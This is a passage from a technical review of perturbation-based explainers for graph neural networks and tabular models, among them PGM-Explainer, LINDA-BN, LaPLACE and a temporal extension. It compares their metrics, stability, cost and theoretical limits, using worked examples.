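- **What they remove.** PGM-Explainer alters nodes' features, while the fidelity scores remove edges. If a node's own features are irrelevant but it passes on messages from other nodes, removing its edges may change the prediction even though altering its features does not.
- **Nodes and edges.** Amara and colleagues gave each edge the average score of the two nodes it joins. Suppose an explainer gives one account a score of 1 and its 50 neighbours 0. All 50 edges then score 0.5, and the choice of ten among them is arbitrary.
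- **The models.** Vu and Thai's models were between 85% and 100% accurate. On the ten real datasets, accuracy ranged from 93% for the Facebook pages down to 29% for the actors. Amara and colleagues found that explainers generally did worse on wrong predictions.
- **The features.** In most of the artificial datasets, every node has the same features. The research papers in one real dataset, Cora, have 1,433 word features each, so the choice of replacement values matters more.

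The faults in PyTorch Geometric's graph explainer cannot be the reason, because Amara and colleagues explained only node predictions and published their results before that code appeared.

Rankings also changed from dataset to dataset within the same study. PageRank did best on the artificial graphs but poorly on the real ones, while Saliency did the opposite. On a 289,000-node graph from eBay, where the task was to explain fraudulent transactions, GNNExplainer was far ahead, and methods that perturb the input generally did better than gradient methods. Rex Ying, who helped create GNNExplainer, is also an author of this study. The eBay task is the closest to the trading platform's problem, so the platform's staff should not rule out PGM-Explainer because of its results on web pages and research papers.

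*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) says that the best method is also unclear in the wider literature, because comparisons on different tasks and models give mixed results, though Saliency is consistently a strong baseline. Most evaluations use graph convolutional networks, which are a simple type, and explainers have much more trouble with some other types. Vu and Thai's digit model was also a graph convolutional network, and one of their referees asked why they had chosen it.

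### Limits on faithfulness, stability and fairness

In *Towards a Rigorous Theoretical Analysis and Evaluation of GNN Explanations* (2021), Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju derived upper limits on how unfaithful an explanation can be to the model, how much it can change when the input changes slightly, and how badly it can fail to preserve the model's fairness or bias towards different groups.

These limits depend on the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is K and an explanation leaves out features of total size d, setting those features to zero changes the output by at most K × d. With K = 2 and d = 0.3, a predicted probability can change by at most 0.6. With d = 3, the limit is 6, which is useless because a probability cannot change by more than 1.

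A limit of this kind applies to any explanation, including a random one, so it can't show that PGM-Explainer chooses good nodes. The limits on stability are more specific, but Agarwal and colleagues derived them for three other methods.

He, Rafiey and colleagues compared PGM-Explainer and six other explainers with random explanations. They call it alarming that, on some datasets, existing methods may struggle to be more faithful than a random choice of edges. Vu and Thai's experiments had no random baseline. For the Bitcoin accounts, one would have shown how often an account picked at random from the target's neighbourhood counts as "not wrong".

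### Stability from one run to the next

PGM-Explainer draws random samples, so its explanation for the same input can change between runs. In the running example with 100 samples and a significance threshold of 0.05, accounts B and C each have a 74% chance of selection. If we treat their selections as independent, two runs disagree on at least one of these accounts about 62% of the time. This falls to about 15% with 200 samples and less than 4% with 400. Any stability score for PGM-Explainer therefore depends partly on the number of samples.

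Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, include this kind of stability in a benchmark of eight explainers on ten tasks, for which they generated about two million explanations. They scale two explanations of the same prediction to length 1, measure the distance between them and subtract half of it from 1. If we apply the formula to selected accounts, with 1 for a selected account and 0 for any other, it gives:

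| First run | Second run | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 1 |
| A, B, C | A, C | 0.70 |
| A, B | C, D | 0.29 |

Two explanations with nothing in common still score 0.29, because scores that are never negative can't point in opposite directions. A stability of 0.7 is worse than it may sound, because here it means that one of the three accounts disappeared.

The same benchmark measures pertinence by removing parts of the input in the order of an explainer's ranking until the prediction changes, and counting the share of steps at which the model's output is lower than under a random order. In the earlier example of prediction-change thresholds, removing A lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.80, and then removing B lowers it to 0.30. A random order does equally well at the first step a quarter of the time and at the second step a third of the time. The ranking A, B, C, D therefore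 scores only 0.71, although no other order would change the prediction sooner. In a group of 63 accounts, random orders would rarely do so well, and the same ranking would score 0.99. This makes pertinence scores hard to compare between graphs of very different sizes.

Nerini and colleagues found that several widely used explainers are very stable but have low pertinence, and that no explainer is best at everything. They included only explainers that score both edges and features. PGM-Explainer selects whole nodes, so it does not qualify, and their survey of existing methods does not mention it. He, Rafiey and colleagues list it as a method that trains a simpler model to imitate the network, but their theoretical analysis covers gradients, Occlusion and GNNExplainer.

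### Running time

Two of Vu and Thai's referees asked how much computation the method needs, and one of them wanted a comparison of running times. The main text of the published paper gives the number of samples but no running times.

Each sample takes one run of the model, so each of Vu and Thai's explanations took 400 to 4,000 runs. If a run takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 runs take under two minutes. For a platform that pays for each use of a model, the number of runs may matter more than the time.

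Explanations for nodes in the same graph can share these runs. Syn 6 has 80 patterns of five nodes. Explaining those 400 nodes separately with 800 samples each would take 320,000 runs, but one shared table would take 800. Sharing doesn't help in graph classification, because every graph needs its own table.

Saliency takes far less computation than PGM-Explainer because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Amara and colleagues found that it was the most efficient of the twelve explainers and had a better characterization score than PGM-Explainer on real data. But it requires access to the network's internal calculations, and the trading platform does not have that access.

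Occlusion is a fairer comparison for PGM-Explainer because both treat the model as a black box. Occlusion removes one edge at a time and records how much the prediction changes. It had the best score in one of the four settings, where the explanation had to account for the model's own prediction and the edges had no weights, but it was 10,000 times slower than Saliency. Testing every edge in the graph takes 5,429 runs of the model on Cora and 217,073 on whichever of the ten datasets has the most edges. PGM-Explainer with 1,000 samples would need fewer runs on seven of the ten. On the other three, which have fewer than 500 edges each, Occlusion would need fewer. Occlusion can also skip edges too far away to affect the target, which reduces PGM-Explainer's advantage on the larger datasets.

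Random perturbation can find inputs that Occlusion misses. In the running example, removing any single account leaves the prediction unchanged, so a version of Occlusion that removes accounts one at a time and records only changes of class would find nothing. PGM-Explainer finds A, B and C because it often alters several accounts at once.

### Testing the network itself

The main argument for a Bayesian network is that its table can show how nodes act together. Researchers could test this directly by drawing new perturbations, using the network to compute the probability that each one changes the prediction, and comparing those probabilities with whether the model's prediction changes. An additive explanation fitted to the same samples as the network would provide a baseline.

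In the running example, with p = 1/2 and plenty of samples, the average squared errors would be:

| Explanation | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always the overall rate of change, 37.5% | 0.234 |
| One weight each for A, B and C, fitted by linear regression | 0.0625 |
| Bayesian network with A and B as parents of the prediction | 0.0625 |
| Bayesian network with A, B and C as parents | 0 |

The full network predicts perfectly, but the one that omits C predicts no better than an additive explanation with three weights, so a size limit of two accounts would remove the network's advantage in accuracy. We don't know how often this happens with real models, because Vu and Thai's experiments don't test the networks on new perturbations. Such a test would take only a few hundred more runs of the model per explanation. It would also reveal tables with too few samples in each row, since their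 probabilities would fit the perturbations used to learn the network better than the new ones.

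## How do related methods choose the variables for the network?

PGM-Explainer selects nodes with pairwise tests and then fits a network to them. LINDA-BN fits one network to all the features and then selects from them. LaPLACE selects before fitting, as PGM-Explainer does, but uses conditional tests. An extension of PGM-Explainer explains predictions that change over time by searching for one network that fits many of them.

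### LINDA-BN: fitting before selecting

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, introduced LINDA-BN for tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers, such as a patient's test results. Every feature lies on a scale from 0 to 1. By default, the method works as follows:

1. It makes 300 altered copies of the row. In each copy, it moves every feature to a random value within 0.1 of the original.
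2. It runs the model on each copy and records the predicted class.
3. It cuts each feature's values into quartiles, which gives every feature four possible states.
4. It fits a Bayesian network to all the features and the predicted class by hill climbing.
5. It reads the Markov blanket of the predicted class off the network. The user sees the whole network if it has at most ten variables, and otherwise only the blanket.

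PGM-Explainer's table records whether the explainer altered a node, while LINDA-BN's records where in its range each new value falls. LINDA-BN can therefore show, for example, that the prediction changes when blood sugar is in its lowest quarter. It also needs no significance threshold, because the search determines which arrows to keep.

The disadvantage is that the selection is only as good as the fitted network. Moreira and colleagues give BIC as their score. With 300 samples, BIC allows a two-class prediction at most three parents with four states each. A fourth parent would bring the penalty to 727 points, but parents can raise the log-likelihood of the prediction's column by at most 300 × ln 2 = 208. Yet in their breast cancer example, the prediction has six parents. The prediction was also practically certain, so parents could barely raise the log-likelihood. The search therefore probably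 used a score with a weaker penalty than the published formula.

LINDA-BN draws the features independently, so a correct network needs no arrows between them. Yet the full network for one case, with 30 features, was too complex for a person to read, and many of its arrows may be noise.

### What the confidence labels measure

Moreira and colleagues use the fitted network to judge whether the prediction is reliable:

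| What the network shows | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Features point at the class, and nearly all copies keep it | high confidence |
| No arrow touches the class | the prediction is wrong |
| Most copies get the opposite class | contrast effect, possibly a wrong prediction |
| The original class is still the most likely, but far from certain | uncertain |

They tested how these verdicts depend on the perturbation range, using neural networks trained on diabetes and breast cancer data. At small ranges, 92% of the diabetes cases counted as high confidence. When the range reached half the feature scale, almost 90% had lost that label and almost 80% counted as uncertain. For breast cancer, wider ranges mainly produced contrast effects.

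Simple geometry can explain much of the diabetes result. Suppose a model approves a loan when one feature is above 0.5, and an applicant is a distance d above that limit. If the range r is larger than d, the share of copies that the model rejects is (1 − d/r)/2, ignoring the ends of the scale:

| Applicant's value | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

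As the range grows, the share approaches 50% for every applicant. The label thus measures how close a case is to the decision boundary, relative to the chosen range. A model can be wrong far from its boundary, and the results at a range of 0.1 show that it often is. These are the shares of diabetes cases labelled high confidence:

| Data | Correct positives | Correct negatives | False positives | False negatives |
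|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87% | 91% | 76% | 74% |
| Test | 76% | 96% | 57% | 86% |

Most of the wrong predictions were labeled "high confidence" too. The diabetes model was right 73.8% of the time, and at the training rates, a prediction with that label would be right only about 77% of the time. Moreira and colleagues write that contrast effects mostly coincide with misclassifications, but in the diabetes test data, contrast effects affected 18% of the correct positives, 14% of the false positives and none of the false negatives.

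### Does an isolated class mean a wrong prediction?

The second verdict in the list is the hardest to defend. Moreira and colleagues reason that a prediction unrelated to every feature is unrealistic and must therefore be incorrect, but the network also shows no link between the class and any feature when the model's output is constant near the input. For the applicant at 0.80, a range of 0.1 leaves all 300 copies approved. The class column then has a single value, so no arrow to or from the class can improve the BIC score. By this rule, the approval would be wrong, although it is the more secure of the two.

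The class can be isolated in the network even if its column isn't constant. If all the changes fall in one quartile of one feature, an arrow improves the BIC score only when at least seven of the 300 copies change class. Hill climbing would also leave the class isolated if the class depended on two features through an exclusive-or.

There is little published evidence for the rule. No case in either dataset had an isolated class at a range of 0.1. Such cases appeared only in the diabetes data, at ranges above 0.2, and the one example that Moreira and colleagues present is a false positive at 0.25. It is puzzling that none appeared at small ranges, where constant predictions should be most common. A weaker penalty in the search would also explain this.

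When the class is isolated, it is safer to conclude that the search found no effect within the chosen range. The user could then widen the range until the prediction starts to change.

### LaPLACE: selecting with conditional tests

Minn (2023), in *LaPLACE*, draws new values for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data. The experiments used 5,000 altered rows per explanation, with continuous features cut into 20 bins. LaPLACE then searches for the Markov blanket of the prediction with IPC-MB, an algorithm that Fu and Desmarais (2008) introduced in *Fast Markov Blanket Discovery Algorithm Via Local Learning within Single Pass*. It finds a blanket without learning a whole network:

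1. It starts by treating every variable as a possible parent or child of the target.
2. It tests each variable against the target with nothing fixed, and drops those that are independent.
3. It repeats the tests with one of the remaining variables fixed, then two, and so on. It drops a variable as soon as fixing some set makes it independent of the target.
4. It runs the same search around each variable that is left, to find other parents of the target's children. A variable found this way joins the blanket if it depends on the target once their shared child is also fixed.

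In the car example with the battery as the target, the first round of tests drops the tank. The next round drops lateness, which is independent of the battery when failure is held fixed, and leaves headlights and failure. The search around failure then finds the tank again, and the tank joins the blanket because it is related to the battery when failure is held fixed.

Grow-Shrink reaches the same blanket but fixes everything it has collected so far. IPC-MB tries the smallest sets first, which avoids some of the large sets that can make other algorithms miss real members of the blanket, according to *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019). LaPLACE uses chi-square tests with a significance threshold of 0.001. With 5,000 samples and a prediction with three classes, the average number of samples per cell is:

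| Variables fixed | Four values per feature | 20 values per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 417 | 83 |
| 1 | 104 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 0.01 |

For features with 20 bins, fixing a single variable already brings the average below the usual minimum of 5.

IPC-MB determines only some of the arrows, so LaPLACE fits a new network to the Markov blanket after the search. It then computes the probability tables by counting, as PGM-Explainer does.

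The conditional tests may be unnecessary here. If LaPLACE draws each feature separately, the true blanket contains only parents of the prediction, as in graph classification, so the fourth step would find nothing. Pairwise tests would detect the same features, with less risk of dropping a real one because of nearly empty cells. IPC-MB doesn't solve the exclusive-or problem either, since its first round would drop both accounts.

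### Does LaPLACE's score measure faithfulness?

Minn compared LaPLACE with LIME and SHAP on two datasets. ALARM contains 10,000 rows generated from a known 37-variable network for monitoring intensive-care patients, with intubation as the target. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the target is whether they reoffended. The model to be explained was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

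Minn scored an explanation by giving classifiers only the features it listed and measuring their weighted F1 on the 20% of the data held out for testing. Weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size.

| Explainer | ALARM, random forest | ALARM, Bayesian network | ALARM, support vector machine | COMPAS, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.953 |
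| SHAP | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| LaPLACE | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 1.000 |

LaPLACE had a small advantage on ALARM because it chose 5.79 features on average, while LIME and SHAP had to choose exactly five. On COMPAS, it did better even though it chose fewer features, 4.70 on average.

The larger problem is that this score measures how well the listed features predict the target in the data, whereas a faithful explanation lists the features that the model uses. In Janzing and colleagues' example, a model returns x₁ and ignores an identical input x₂. An explanation that listed only x₂ would get a perfect F1 score but be completely wrong about the model.

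The perfect score on COMPAS is also suspicious. Nobody can predict reoffending without error, so one of the 27 features probably records the outcome in some form. An explanation that exposed such a feature would be useful, but the F1 score doesn't measure whether the random forest relied on it. A more direct test would alter the listed features and check whether the forest's prediction changes.

Minn's second measure is consistency, the entropy of the features listed across all the explanations. Lower values mean the explanations agree more. On ALARM, LaPLACE scored 2.72, LIME 3.78 and SHAP 4.23. On COMPAS, LaPLACE scored 2.31, LIME 3.79 and SHAP 3.93. If these figures are in bits, 2.31 corresponds to about five equally common features. LaPLACE's COMPAS explanations listed 4.70 features on average, so they must have listed nearly the same features for every defendant.

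LaPLACE's consistency isn't necessarily a strength. The fraud model in the running example depends only on A when A's flag is the only one equal to 1, and only on B and C when their flags are the only ones equal to 1. An explainer that listed A, B and C in both cases would be perfectly consistent but wrong each time. LaPLACE's consistency may come from its perturbations, since drawing values from the whole training distribution can leave little of the original case in the altered rows.

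### Is the explanation causal?

Minn describes LaPLACE's output as a cause-and-effect explanation. This description is mostly justified for the selection of features, because the program sets their values at random.

LaPLACE's arrows can't be read the same way, because it has no equivalent of the no-child constraint and can draw arrows from the prediction to the features. As with the Bitcoin accounts, a feature that changes the prediction doesn't necessarily cause the real outcome, such as reoffending.

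Minn also suggests that the blanket can expose indirect bias, where a model without access to race or gender relies on features correlated with them. The blanket would not expose this bias if each feature's values were drawn separately. A feature that the model never receives can't affect the output, and separate draws break its correlation with the features that do. An auditor would have to look for such correlations in the original data.

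### One network for many time steps

A temporal graph neural network makes predictions from a series of graphs, such as traffic speeds on a city's roads measured every 15 minutes. It carries information from one time step to the next in a hidden state. He, Vu and colleagues (2022) extended PGM-Explainer to these models in *An Explainer for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*.

Their explainer computes the hidden state from the original data and holds it fixed. It then alters only the latest features and fits a separate Bayesian network for each time step. This avoids treating every past speed as another feature, but it also hides the influence of the past. If a traffic jam from half an hour ago determined the prediction through the hidden state, altering the current speeds will not reveal it.

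A day of 15-minute steps yields 96 networks, too many to read. He and colleagues therefore look for a network that fits a long period. Their temporal BIC score, TBIC, averages a network's BIC score over the perturbation tables D_t of the m time steps in a window. They then subtract the score of a network without arrows, B₀:

TBIC(B) = (1/m) Σ BIC(B, D_t)

F(B) = TBIC(B) − TBIC(B₀)

F is the average gain from the network's arrows. He and colleagues call a network "interesting" in a window if F exceeds a threshold, and "dominant" if no other interesting network covers a longer window that contains this one. Suppose two networks, P and Q, have these gains and the threshold is 35:

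| Network | 7:00 | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

Over all four hours, P averages 30 and Q averages 25, so neither passes the threshold. From 7:00 to 9:00, P averages 40 and becomes dominant, although it is below the threshold at 7:00. From 9:00 to 10:00, Q averages 40 and becomes dominant.

Checking every window of a 96-step day for every network would take about 447,000 comparisons. He and colleagues save time by starting with the longest window and shortening it by one step at either end. Once a network passes, they skip all the shorter windows inside its window. Their pseudocode also moves on after the first network that passes, so if two networks would pass for the same window, the user sees only the one listed first.

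They tested the method on taxi speeds from 156 roads in Shenzhen, with 1,000 samples per time step and a 20% chance of altering each road. The threshold for F was 1,400. To reach it with 1,000 samples, the arrows must make each row of the table about four times as probable on average, even after the penalty. The gain grows with the number of samples, so the same threshold would require a smaller improvement per row in a larger table.

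For one road, the method found dominant networks for 3:00–4:00, 6:00–8:00 and 19:00–23:00. Three other roads influenced the prediction in the early morning, and almost all roads within two edges did in the evening. He and colleagues hypothesise that traffic was heavier in the evening, which they could have checked directly from the speeds they had. A denser network might also mean only that the model's predictions crossed the cut-off for a change more easily at that time of day. The study does not compare its explanations with known correct ones or with those from other explainers, so it shows that the method can summarise a day but not that the summaries are right.

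### What perturbation cannot reveal

In the later paper *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks*, Vu and Thai (2023) proved that an explainer that only alters inputs cannot discover some facts about a model. They constructed pairs of models that work differently inside but respond identically to a given kind of perturbation. Any explainer that uses only the responses must give both models the same explanation, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

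**Altering nodes can't reveal the path.** In one example, four nodes form a square, and the prediction for node 1 is the largest value seen so far at node 3, the opposite corner. One model passes this value through node 2 and the other through node 4. Both models give the same outputs for any node features up to a limit, which the construction can make as large as desired. An explainer that relies on altering nodes must therefore include both nodes 2 and 4 or neither.

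Removing edges can't reveal every contributing node. For example, suppose three nodes form a line, 1–2–3. One model returns the larger of the values at nodes 2 and 3, and another returns only the value at node 2. If node 2 has the value 5 and node 3 has 3, both models return 5, and they still agree if the explainer removes either edge. Changing the nodes' features would distinguish them, because lowering node 2's value to 1 makes the first model return 3 and the second return 1.

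**Altering features and removing edges together can't reveal where the memory is.** On the same line of nodes, two models output the largest value that node 3 has ever had. One stores this value at node 1 and the other at node 3. If removing an edge removes it at every time step, no combination of the two methods can distinguish these models.

Removing an edge at only one time step could address the problem shown by the third result. Vu and Thai propose this kind of temporal perturbation. Suppose node 3 has the value 7 at the first step and 4 at the second, and the explainer removes the edge between nodes 2 and 3 at the second step. The model that stores the maximum at node 1 still returns 7, while the other returns 0 because the 7 can no longer reach node 1.

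The first two results also apply to ordinary graph neural networks, and the first applies directly to PGM-Explainer because PGM-Explainer alters only node features. How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. The trading platform's staff want to know which accounts' data change a label, so two models that respond identically to every such change should get the same explanation. An engineer who wants to know which connections carried the information needs another method.

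Vu and Thai showed that such pairs can arise from trained components by combining separately trained layers into pairs of traffic models for Shenzhen and Los Angeles. The models in each pair had identical outputs but used memory differently. The experiments did not measure how often ordinary training leads to the same ambiguity. Vu and Thai also tested GNNExplainer on a ring of six nodes where the correct path was known. With node perturbation, it found all the correct edges but also selected half of the incorrect ones. Removing edges and measuring the effect identified the path perfectly.

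### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods for temporal models address the problem of memory without a Bayesian network. *Method for Explaining Regression Prediction Results Using Machine Learning on Temporal Graph Data* (Hanano and Harada, 2025) cites both the temporal extension and the proofs of its limits. Its method hides one edge at two consecutive time steps and measures the joint effect, then subtracts the effects of hiding the edge at each step alone. If the separate effects are 3 and 2 and the joint effect is 9, the interval between the steps gets an importance of 4. This can detect two steps that substitute for each other, because hiding both has an effect even though hiding either one alone does not.

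They applied the method to a model of influenza in Chiba Prefecture, Japan. Each health centre's link to its own past mattered most when infections were rising quickly, and links between centres mattered more as the epidemic subsided. However, they appear to retrain the model each time they hide an edge, so an edge's importance would describe what it contributes to learning rather than how one trained model uses it.

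Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) instead trace a prediction backwards through the model's calculations, including the stage that updates its memory. They argue that earlier explainers overlooked this stage, even though it usually captures long-term dependencies. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* makes the same criticism and also traces predictions back through the memory. Both methods require access to the model's internal calculations. *Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* looks for the parts of a changing graph that are responsible for an output, and gives less weight to older influences.

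For other kinds of data, *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) fits curves made of joined segments to samples drawn from a ball around the input. Its error in reproducing the model's output was on average 32% lower than that of the methods it was compared with. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) uses Bayesian linear regression, which produces one weight per feature with an estimate of its uncertainty, rather than a network.

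### The four network methods compared

The samples and thresholds below are those of the published experiments or defaults:

| | PGM-Explainer | LINDA-BN | LaPLACE | Temporal extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | replaces the features of random nodes | moves every feature by up to 0.1 | draws features from the training distribution | alters random nodes at the latest time step |
| Samples | 400 to 4,000 | 300 | 5,000 | 1,000 per time step |
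| Test for selection | pairwise, usually chi-square | none | conditional chi-square | as in PGM-Explainer |
| Threshold | p-value, 0.05 in common software | none | p-value, 0.001 | average BIC gain of 1,400 for a window |
| Order of steps | select, then fit | fit, then select | select, then fit | select and fit at each time step, then compare across time |
| Output | network of the selected nodes | whole network, or the blanket if there are more than ten variables | network of the blanket | networks, each with the period it fits |
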